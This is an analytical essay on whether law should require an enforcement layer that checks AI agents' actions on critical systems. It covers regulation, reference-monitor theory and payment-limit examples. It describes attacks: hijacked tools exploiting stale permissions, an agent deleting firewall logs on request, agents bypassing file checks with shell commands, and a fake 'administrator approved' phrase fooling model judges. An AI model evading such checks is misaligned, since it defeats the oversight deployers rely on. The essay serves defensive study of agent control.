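# Should deployers be required to put an enforcement layer between AI agents and critical systems?

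## AI agents in critical systems and what deployers must do today

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through software tools. A model that logs in to a payment system and transfers money is acting as an agent, but the same model is not if it only explains to a user how to make the transfer. Most agents today run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write text themselves, including commands for other software. Organisations increasingly use agents in sectors the public depends on, and governments have begun to ask what precautions those organisations should take. One proposal is to require by law an enforcement layer, which is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

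The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations, and the proposal concerns deployers. A critical system is one whose failure or misuse can endanger life, essential services or financial stability.

If a water company lets an agent adjust its pumps, the company is the deployer, the software firm that sold it the agent is the developer, and the pump controls are the critical system. The enforcement layer might be a small program between the agent and the controls that blocks any command that would take the pressure outside a fixed range. At a bank, an agent might check invoices and release payments, and the layer would hold every payment above a certain sum until an employee approved it. At a hospital, an agent might enter medication orders into patient records, and the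 layer would reject any dose above the maximum for that drug. Writing the maximum dose into the agent's instructions would not be an enforcement layer, because the limit would hold only as long as the agent followed it.

### How far agents act on these systems

It is hard to tell how much agents already do in critical infrastructure and defence. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom noted in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that agents increasingly operate in these sectors. They gave no figure, and the cases they described are hypothetical.

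*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies issued in December 2025, gives a more detailed picture for industrial companies. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical devices such as pumps, turbines, valves and traffic signals. The agencies sort the uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial company's systems into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, local controllers and control rooms are above them, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5. On the lower levels, companies typically use single-purpose predictive models, for example to flag a machine that is behaving oddly or forecast when a part will wear out. Language models and agents appear only in the business networks, where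 they sometimes work on data exported from the plant.

In late 2025, AI inside the plant mostly advised and a person decided. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. These models do act, but they are far from being agents that plan their own work. A year ago, CISA and its partners also expected equipment makers to sell more devices whose built-in AI can modify how a process runs. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may miss hazards that it misses, and may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. Such operators still formally make the decision even when AI only advises, but it is doubtful how much of a check they provide.

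AI agents mostly run on business networks, which is somewhat reassuring for utilities but much less so for banks and hospitals. In a utility, the Purdue levels separate the office network from the equipment that runs the plant. A bank has no comparable separation because its ledgers and payment systems are business systems, so an agent with the right permissions can already operate them. Much the same is true of a hospital's patient records.

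### Binding law: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law that places duties directly on deployers. As adopted in 2024, the Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those with uses listed in Annex III. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that sets the pressure in a gas main plausibly qualifies, but one that orders spare parts for the same gas company does not.

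The list covers banks and hospitals less well. In finance, Annex III includes systems that score people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not an agent that releases payments. In healthcare, it includes emergency triage, and a separate route in the Act makes AI in many medical devices high-risk, but an agent that allocates beds or moves records between departments may fall outside both. An organisation can therefore run an agent on a system that is critical in the ordinary sense and have none of the high-risk duties.

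Where the duties apply, Article 14 covers human oversight and applies first to the provider, which must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

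Article 26 requires a deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must monitor how the system runs and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them. Article 26 explicitly lets the deployer decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight.

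Unlike a check on each action, a stop button only lets someone end a run of bad commands after noticing the first. That may be enough for a reservoir that takes hours to drain, but it is of little use for a payment that clears in seconds. The Act doesn't require an enforcement layer, but if a provider decided that one was the best way to satisfy Article 14 and wrote it into the instructions, Article 26 would oblige the deployer to use it. The Act does have a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The drafters evidently knew how to require a check before action, but for infrastructure they chose a more general duty of oversight.

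The Act brings its duties in by stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later start for the high-risk ones.

### Guidance from the cyber agencies

Cyber agencies have been far more specific about agents than legislators have, though their advice is not binding. The main recommendation from ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partners is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out all three examples above: the agents at the pumps, the payment system and the medication orders. Yet the agencies address operators of critical infrastructure throughout and give detailed advice on high-impact actions. Presumably they expect some deployers to exceed the recommended limits, and some agents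 to gradually take on larger tasks than they were given. They ask for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work without a person's involvement.

Their hypothetical cases best show why they want a check on every action. In one, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. The organisation grants it wide access at start-up, and the system never checks again whether a request is proper. An attacker then takes over a third-party scheduling component that the agent relies on. Because the agent still has its old permissions, the attacker reaches account-management functions and, from there, neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If the system had verified each request, the old permissions would have been much less useful to the attacker.

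As a remedy, the agencies propose continuous authentication at runtime with "centralised policy decision points for each action". In network security, a policy decision point is the component that decides whether to grant a user or program access to something. This is the closest the official guidance comes to an enforcement layer. However, a typical policy decision point checks only who is making the request and what they are allowed to access, not whether the action itself is sensible.

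In a second case, an organisation has an agent that installs software patches, with broad permission to write to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Its permissions cover the deletion, so a check on its identity and entitlements would allow it. Only a rule about the action, or about who may request it, would block the deletion.

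ASD's ACSC and its partners do recommend such rules elsewhere in the document. Deployers should explicitly list forbidden actions, apply safety policies at the interfaces through which software accepts commands, and set constraints that agents cannot override. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. Any request to delete logs or audit records should be quarantined until a person approves it. In uncertain situations, agents should by default stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer. A deployer who did all this would have something very like an enforcement layer, though the agencies don't describe it as a single component or say how independent of the agent it must be.

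The advice on independence is mixed. One recommendation is to deploy a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution. That agent may well run on a similar model and be manipulated in the same way as the first, which would make it a weaker check than a fixed rule on payment size. The agencies address this by telling deployers not to rely on any single security mechanism. They want simple rule-based filters, anomaly detection and specialised machine learning models to monitor for prohibited behaviour in overlapping layers, which makes an enforcement layer one safeguard among several.

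The agencies also want people to approve some actions. The system's designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, need approval in advance. The agencies would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but for high stakes they want a person to approve as well.

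The agencies advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks and caution against treating it as a separate discipline, which opponents of a special mandate can fairly cite. They also say that standards are immature and that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This complicates a mandate, because a regulator that required an enforcement layer would need some way to tell whether it worked. Leaving the choice to deployers doesn't solve the problem, because they have no better tests than the regulator does. Until methods improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to value reversibility and containment above efficiency.

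The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners are narrower, and firmer where human safety is at stake. Because AI may be unreliable and language models can fabricate plausible but false information, the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. Where AI updates the logic that controls a process, they advise owners to build in points at which a person can intervene. Safety thresholds or readings from a different sensor might trigger these interventions.

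Another reason the agencies give for caution is that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing some control processes need. An enforcement layer would add further delay, so this objection partly applies to it as well.

Much of the principles' advice is to limit what an agent can do, which avoids the need to check its actions. Owners should prefer designs that push data out of the plant network for the AI to analyse and give the AI no standing access back in. In an example from CISA and its partners, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance can read plant data but cannot write to the plant. If the model is wrong, the company replaces a part too early or too late, which is costly, but engineers have a chance to catch the mistake. For systems that help control the plant, owners should set thresholds at which the process falls back to conventional automation or manual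 operation, and should secure vendor contracts that let the operator switch AI features off.

The agencies concede that existing international AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications industrial plants require. They also state that all actions under the document are voluntary.

### The United States

US federal action in 2026 has focused on cyber defence and the most capable models, with few provisions for deployers of agents. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It tells CISA to issue binding directives, but these are for civilian federal systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order aims to give rural hospitals,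 community banks and local utilities easier access to security tools, and it places no new duties on them. A clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws is voluntary, as is a framework under which developers can show the government their most capable models before release.

The order mentions agents once, in a section on crime. The president directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to access data unlawfully. The order does not address failures such as a hospital's own agent overwriting the wrong records.

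The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), dated 26 August, concerns the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. According to *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* (Greig, 2026), the order bans the acquisition of foreign-made technology for managing power because it may contain hidden means of access for foreign governments. The order followed attacks on water utilities in at least 12 states in July, Greig reports. It addresses threats from foreign suppliers and intruders, but not mistakes by an AI agent that a utility has installed on purpose.

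The administration has shown little sign of wanting to go further. When the White House presented another executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September, the vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Bank supervisors are the most likely source of pressure in the meantime. In October 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* (2026) that American and European banking regulators were scrutinising banks' use of agents, their security safeguards and their ability to recover from serious disruption. This scrutiny does not create a rule, so a bank could respond with an enforcement layer, with human sign-off or by keeping agents away from payments. But supervisors can press a bank to fix a weakness without new legislation, so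 their questions carry more weight than the cyber agencies' advice.

### Whether anyone yet requires an enforcement layer

Neither the EU's AI Act nor these US federal measures require a utility, a bank or a hospital to place an independent enforcement layer between an agent and the systems it runs. The Five Eyes agencies recommend most of the parts of such a layer, but deployers don't have to follow their recommendations. Older sector rules on grid security, payment card data, medical devices and trading still apply, whatever software is used. The trading rules are the closest to the proposal, because they already require American brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange, whether a person or a program placed them.

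## How an enforcement layer works and what it can enforce

### The reference monitor

The idea of an enforcement layer comes from military computing. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but it feared that someone with a legitimate account would write a program to take over a machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

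Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the time met none of these requirements. Most of it ran with its memory checks switched off, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson put little faith in break-in tests as proof of security, because a failed attempt shows only that one team found no way in.

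An AI agent is in much the same position as the Air Force's untrusted user. It has a legitimate account, can often write and run its own programs, and may do harm by mistake or because an outsider has manipulated it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term "complete mediation" for the rule that a system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also recommends listing what a system permits instead of what it forbids, because users soon complain if the system refuses an action that should be permitted, but probably nobody notices if it allows a dangerous action that someone forgot to forbid.

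According to both works, even a perfect monitor would leave much unprotected. Anderson's design assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and that the hardware works. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that focusing narrowly on such mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may lead to false confidence in the whole system.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The policy, meaning the machine-readable rules by which the layer decides, has three parts:

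- The layer blocks any payment to an account that is not on a list of approved payees.
- It holds any payment above €10,000 until an employee approves it.
- It also holds any payment that would take the day's total to one payee above €15,000.

The agent reads a €4,000 invoice from a cleaning firm and proposes a payment. The proposal is a structured message with fields for the account, the amount and a reference. It goes to the enforcement layer, because the agent has no other route to the payment system. The layer looks up the rules and the facts they depend on: whether the account is on the list, and how much the firm has already received that day. The payment complies with the rules, so the layer submits it using a key the agent has never held. The layer then records the proposal, the decision and the result in a log the agent cannot alter.

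Later the agent reads another €4,000 invoice, apparently from the same firm but with a new account number. It proposes the payment, and the layer blocks it because the account is not on the list. The layer never reads the invoice, so it blocks the payment even if the invoice is a forgery that fooled the agent. The layer must then report the refusal to the agent, which might otherwise mark the invoice as paid. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents, includes this step to prevent that kind of error.

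Keeping credentials away from the agent matters as much as the rules do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out the approved operation. It also shows how a user's limit can be lost. If a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail server will check that permission correctly and let the agent write to anyone. The bank would make the same mistake if its layer approved the €4,000 payment by giving the agent a credential that works for any payment.

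Another weak point is the moment between the decision and the payment, when the amount or the account could still change. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who work at a security company, address this in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) by tying each approval to one exact action and letting the system use it only once. They ran 100 trials on simulated transfers, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval, and exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. They make clear that this does not rule out other routes to the payment system, which depend on how the deployer sets things up.

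The bank must also decide what happens if the layer breaks down. It can fail closed, which stops all the agent's payments, or fail open, which lets them through unchecked. For suppliers' invoices, failing closed does little harm beyond delaying some payments. The choice is harder for a hospital, where failing closed would stop every medication order.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

Next, a builder sends an invoice for €18,000. A single payment would need an employee's approval, but the agent proposes two payments of €9,000, perhaps because the builder asked for them. The layer makes the following decisions that day.

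| Proposed payment | Approved account? | €10,000 or less? | Day's total to this payee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 to the cleaning firm | Yes | Yes | €4,000 | Allow |
| €4,000 to the unknown account | No | Yes | €4,000 | Block |
| €9,000 to the builder | Yes | Yes | €9,000 | Allow |
| Another €9,000 to the builder | Yes | Yes | €18,000 | Hold for an employee |

Both halves of the builder's invoice pass the checks on account and amount. Only the running total catches the split, after the first €9,000 has been paid. An invoice for €12,000 would still pass in two halves, and so would the €18,000 if the agent paid one half just before midnight and the other just after. Lowering the daily limit to €10,000 would catch the split €12,000 invoice, but employees would then have to approve payments whenever a builder sent two genuine €6,000 invoices on the same day.

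In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) give a general account of such rules. All three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops software of this kind. They write a policy as a function, π(A, P, s*, Σ), where A is the agent and what the organisation has registered about it, P is the path of steps the agent has taken so far, s* is the step it now proposes, and Σ is a record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would break the policy, which for most practical rules is either 0 or 1.

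Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. If an agent is allowed to read customer records and to send email, access control cannot stop it from reading the records and then sending an email. Instructions in the agent's prompt do not count as a policy in this account, because nothing enforces them. The layer rarely needs to reread the whole path, because it can keep a few running values, such as the total paid to each payee that day.

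To keep those values correct, the layer must observe even the steps it would never block. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes this point by separating mediation, which is observing a step and checking it against policy, from enforcement, which is intervening in it. A layer that observed only payments above €10,000 would not have the total it needs to detect the split.

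The bank needs the shared record Σ once it runs two payment agents. If each agent keeps its own total, each can pay the builder €9,000 without counting the other's payment. A shared total can also fail if the layer reads it for both payments before updating it for either. Zhou and Zhang's remedy is to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

Retries are harder for an enforcement layer to handle. If the payment system does not respond in time, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. Conventional software repeats the request with the same identifier so the receiving system can detect the duplicate. An agent may instead change the amount, split the request or switch to another tool, so the new request no longer matches the old one.

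Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan ways around the rules. They consider this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile, because an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to stay just below each threshold.

### Where the layer sits

An enforcement layer can guarantee compliance only if the agent cannot bypass it. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent itself calls the policy engine and could skip the call, and enforced if every action must pass through the engine before it executes. In Kyvvu's own product, agents call the engine before each step, so a buyer would need to find out whether an agent can act without calling it.

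A check is easiest to add inside the agent framework, the software that runs the model and passes its requests to tools. There it has access to the task, the conversation and the earlier steps. But it runs alongside the agent, so an agent that can write code may be able to bypass it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes command-line agents that check file paths in one tool but not in another. After the file tool refuses to write a file, the agent can still write it by running a command. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that the built-in controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run did not reliably stop its actions in any of six widely used frameworks.

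A gateway is a separate service between the agent and its tools. The agent cannot rewrite it, and one gateway can apply the same policy to many agents. But it covers only the calls that pass through it. If the bank's agent found a password in an old configuration file and wrote a script to log in to the payment system directly, the payment would bypass the gateway. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists other routes a deployer has to close, including retries, alternative credentials and background programs. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), whether the layer has sole authority over the protected resource matters more than whether it is a gateway or a library built into other software.

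A check inside the payment system would catch the script, because it applies to every payment regardless of route. But it doesn't cover what the agent does in other systems. If the agent can edit supplier records, it might add a fraudster's account to the approved list, and a payment to that account would then pass the check. The check also receives only the payment request, without the invoice or the task behind it. If the agent shares a login with employees, the check can't distinguish the agent's payments from theirs.

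A monitor can also surround the agent's whole machine. *Kairos* places its monitor where data enters and leaves the computer, so it covers every channel and not just the actions the agent declares, but it has less context there. Whether an action is proper often depends on where the data came from, which the monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that can only allow or block actions will therefore either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. It would make sense for the bank to enforce limits on amounts in the payment system and rules that need context at a gateway. The payment system would still catch whatever went around the gateway.

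Complete mediation is hard to achieve even in a system designed for it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system whose core checks agents' actions. Its author first claimed that the checks covered all 123 paths from agent to system, but withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, 43 of them covered.

A deployer can at least test for gaps. *ZeroGate* recommends calling the protected system directly with the agent's real credentials, then switching the layer off and confirming that nothing else can carry out the protected operation. It also distinguishes enforcement from "shadow" operation, in which the layer records what it would have decided but stops nothing. Kaptein and colleagues sensibly recommend trying new rules this way first, but the layer would protect nothing if the company never went on to enforce them.

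### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Even a perfectly placed layer cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) identified the limits of any mechanism that watches a system's steps and stops it before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism must base its decision on the current run so far, not on what the system will do later or could have done instead. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

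A rule is a safety property if every sequence of actions that breaks it contains a point after which no continuation can make the sequence acceptable again. "Never pay one supplier more than €15,000 in a day" is a safety property, because once the bank has paid a supplier €18,000 in a day, nothing that follows undoes the violation. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because however long an invoice has been waiting, the agent might still pay it tomorrow, so there is never a moment at which the layer could step in.

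Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it blocks any message the program tries to send. In another example, a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except deliver the service. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

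The rule "pay within 30 days" is a safety property, since a missed deadline is final, but no monitor can enforce it because blocking the agent does not stop time from passing. Similarly, a layer can refuse a command that would raise the pressure in a gas main, but if the pressure is already rising by itself, refusing commands will not bring it down.

A monitor also cannot enforce rules about information flow, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the system would have sent if the secret had been different. It can only enforce a cruder rule that is strict enough to prevent leaks, such as the ban on sending after reading. Cruder rules block more harmless work.

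All this assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor receives every relevant step. Schneider notes that a system may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that the rule works only if its writers have found them all.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents that use tools. In the paper, a gate decides on each action before it takes effect. A gate is sound if it never lets a violation through, and transparent if it never blocks or changes an action in a compliant sequence. Given true answers to the factual questions in the policy, a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell acceptable histories from unacceptable ones.

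A daily limit passes this test. In Ray's notation, the gate allows a payment if spent + v ≤ c, where "spent" is the total already paid to that recipient that day, v is the new amount and c is the limit. The builder's second payment fails this condition because 9,000 + 9,000 is more than 15,000. The gate needs a running total for each recipient and a clock that the agent cannot change.

Irreversible actions further narrow the range of enforceable rules. If the bank wants every payment to be followed by a confirmation, a system could enforce this by holding the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrived. Ray's gate cannot, because it must decide at once and a payment cannot be taken back. This favors designs such as *Kairos*, which holds outgoing actions in a staging area before releasing them, but only where the delay does no harm.

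Ray also examined whether software can check a policy before anyone relies on it, for example to find out if its rules would ever block anything. He proved that no program can answer this in every case when a policy has two counters that can go up and down and its rules can test whether a counter is zero. A program can answer it when the rules only compare steadily rising totals with fixed limits, although a large policy may take a long time to check. The bank's rules are of this simpler kind, and auditors have good reason to prefer such rules because software can check them.

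### Which aims suit a check before the action

Many of the things that regulators want from AI are not rules of this form. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a test for telling which aims belong in an enforcement layer. An aim is a good candidate if:

- the harm has to be prevented beforehand
- software can observe the relevant facts before the action
- the rule is precise
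- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement
- mistakes are hard to undo
- the layer can produce a clear record of what it did

Koch applies the test to an agent that buys supplies for a company. Rules that only approved vendors may receive orders and that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 both score high. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly scores low because no precise rule captures fairness, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, audits and human review. He has not tried the method on real deployments, but it gives plausible answers in other settings. In a hospital, a maximum dose for each drug would score high, while a requirement to choose the right drug for the patient would score low, even though choosing the wrong drug may well be a more common mistake than exceeding the maximum dose.

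Koch adds that such checks work best when the deployer has already narrowed what the agent can do. For example, a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce on an agent with only purchasing tools.

### Fixed rules and model judges

When no precise rule captures an aim, developers often use a second AI model to judge whether each proposed action is acceptable. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to outsiders. People can phrase personal information in many ways, so the model has to interpret the text, and it will sometimes be wrong.

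A judge can miss violations or block harmless actions. For each rate of misses, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and Ray shows that combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it. A deployer can set the judge's threshold so that the chance of a violation getting through during a task stays below a chosen level, δ. One way is to limit the chance of missing any single violation to δ/H, where H is the number of actions in the task. For a 5% limit over 20 actions, the judge may miss only one violation in 400. The guarantee holds only if the violations used to set the threshold resemble those the judge will encounter in use.

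Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. With a limit of 5% on missed violations, the method made every judge block everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because half of the 35 violations is too few examples to support a 5% guarantee, even for a perfect judge. At the more informative limit of 10%, one of the better judges, Google's small model Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

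Attackers can make a model judge less reliable. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that even a judge that runs separately from the agent has to read the text of the action, some of which an attacker may have written. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, 8 of 11 judges missed clearly more violations, with their miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points.

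In his formula, if an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η, the limit on the chance of an unsafe task grows from δ to δ + Hη, where H is the number of actions. With 20 actions and an η of 0.2, the limit is far above 1, so the guarantee is worthless because no probability can exceed 1. A rule that compares an amount with €10,000 doesn't have this weakness, because the wording on an invoice can't change the comparison.

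Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray proves that two systems can behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges, yet perform differently once the gate is on. In his reruns, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. A deployer therefore cannot use recordings of an agent running without a gate to predict how well a judge will work once the gate is on.

Still, judges can use context that fixed rules ignore. Another of Ray's tests used 123 pairs of cases. Within each pair, the action and instruction were the same, and only the source of the instruction differed: the user or untrusted content. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rated the untrusted version as riskier in about 97% of pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 56%, and one with 0.5 billion did no better than chance. A rule that checks only the payee and amount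 could not distinguish the two versions in any pair. A fixed rule could use the source of an instruction, but only if the surrounding software reliably recorded it.

For Kaptein and colleagues, accountability is the decisive argument for fixed rules. A fixed rule always gives the same decision for the same inputs, so an auditor can replay the log and check each decision. They also allow model judges, but treat a judge's verdict as one more step in the path, which a fixed rule can then take into account.

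Schneider's work suggests a way to combine the two. When several monitors run together and each can only block, they enforce all their rules. The bank could therefore add a judge that reads invoices and holds suspicious payments for an employee. As long as the judge could not approve a payment that the fixed rules would stop, an attacker who fooled it would still face the payee list and the limits. Employees would have to deal with more false alarms.

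## The case for requiring an enforcement layer

A utility, bank or hospital can install an enforcement layer today if it wants one. The argument for making it compulsory is that too few will do so, or that they will install weak ones. At its strongest, it has four premises:

1. When an agent fails on a critical system, much of the harm falls on customers, patients and connected networks. The deployer does not bear that harm, so it spends too little on preventing it.
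2. Nobody can yet certify in advance that an agent will behave safely, so some of the protection has to come from a check outside the agent while it runs.
3. A team that wants its agent to run will choose a weak check and loosen it whenever it gets in the way.
4. A deployer that accepts the cost and delay of a strong check on its own will lose ground to rivals that don't.

By this argument, the law should require every deployer to put an enforcement layer between its agents and any critical system, and should bar the team that runs the agent from controlling the layer.

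It is hard to find anyone, including legislators and campaign groups, who publicly defends the whole argument. The points about outsiders and competition come mostly from economists, and the points about testing and checks come mostly from engineers. Many of these economists and engineers want a remedy other than a required enforcement layer.

### Harm to outsiders

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that deploy AI, defines the expected damage to society from a security breach as (1 + e) · p · L, where p is the probability of a breach, L is the firm's own loss, and e is the harm to everyone else as a multiple of that loss.

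Suppose a breach would cost a water company €1 million and its customers €4 million, so that e is 4, and the chance of a breach is 2% a year. An enforcement layer that costs €30,000 a year would halve that chance. This would reduce society's expected losses by €50,000 a year, which is more than the layer costs, but the company would save only €10,000 of that, so it would not buy the layer.

In the model, such a firm may deploy more AI than is best for society. The model includes a regulator that can restrict deployment but cannot directly control how the firm defends itself. Requiring an enforcement layer would be an attempt to control part of that defence.

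*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) breaks expected harm down into the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and propagation (how far an error spreads). In its example, an agent places forty orders before anyone looks, which a clerk would be unlikely to do. An enforcement layer does little to reduce the probability of a mistake, but it can limit the agent's authority and stop the mistake from spreading.

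The argument about outsiders is stronger in some sectors than in others. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in US critical infrastructure, contrasts a bank, where a failed model might trigger an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed control system might cut off power or water. The bank example understates the damage an agent with access to payments could do. Still, a bank that pays a forged invoice bears most of the loss itself, while much of the harm from a burst water main falls on people outside the water company.

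There is little direct evidence that deployers spend too little. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by RAND, the American research organisation, only one in five companies already adopting AI said they had a "mature model for governance of autonomous agents". The companies were assessing themselves, and the survey doesn't show whether better governance would have been worth its cost.

Even if deployers underinvest, an enforcement layer is only one possible response. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models users who let agents operate their accounts on online platforms, concludes that private incentives to reduce risks to third parties are generally too weak unless payments between the parties, liability rules or certification requirements correct them. Proponents of a compulsory layer therefore need to show that certification and liability are not enough.

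### Why certification is not enough

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says agents are difficult to validate because they work in open-ended settings, their tools give attackers new ways in, and long plans or interactions between agents can produce unexpected behaviour. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) adds that evaluations show how an agent behaves under test, but not whether a hospital or bank has enough evidence to deploy it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that tests done before release cannot cover how some systems adapt once they are in use.

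*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes using simulations to certify agents before deployment, but it also adds a monitor for agents in use. The monitor checks each event and, if it breaks a safety rule, pauses the agent, rolls the action back or alerts a person. Because the monitor responds after an event has happened, it would work better for a database whose records can be restored than for payments that can't be reversed.

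An enforcement layer can limit an agent even when nobody can predict the agent's behaviour. Das (2026) applies this idea to critical systems in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws*, an internet draft. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Das argues that a written rule cannot prevent a machine from breaking it, and that an agent can reroute power or water before anyone has time to react. He would therefore block any consequential action that lacks current, verifiable approval for that exact action.

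In one of his examples, an agent at an industrial site proposes to open a valve to 80%. The site's policy lets the agent open it up to 35% by itself. Anything above that requires current sensor readings, a safe pressure and an operator's approval. The layer can enforce these rules without determining whether 80% is the best setting. But someone has to choose the 35% limit, and the layer would enforce a bad limit as reliably as a good one.

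Albus W. (2026) also argues, in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, that the software around the model should enforce safety, and suggests that researchers have neglected this. An audit of the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 found roughly 8 to 12 times as many papers on making models safe in training as on safety in deployment. Titles are a rough guide to what papers cover, but if the imbalance is real, it also weakens the case for a mandate, because regulators would have less research to draw on when deciding what to require.

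### Oversight of each action

Another argument is that EU law already points towards a check on each action. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post debated on the European Commission's Futurium forum in April and May 2026, starts from the requirement of effective human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act. In its example, an agent with permission to read, export and delete data takes a series of steps that each look harmless but together steal the data and destroy the original. The post concludes that a deployer needs a recorded decision for every consequential action. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a review by practitioners in regulated finance, similarly holds that Article 14 assumes a point at which someone can intercept an action.

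This interpretation infers a lot from the Act, which by the post's own account prescribes no technical architecture. The post's argument is more convincing about what effective oversight of agents should involve than about what the law now requires.

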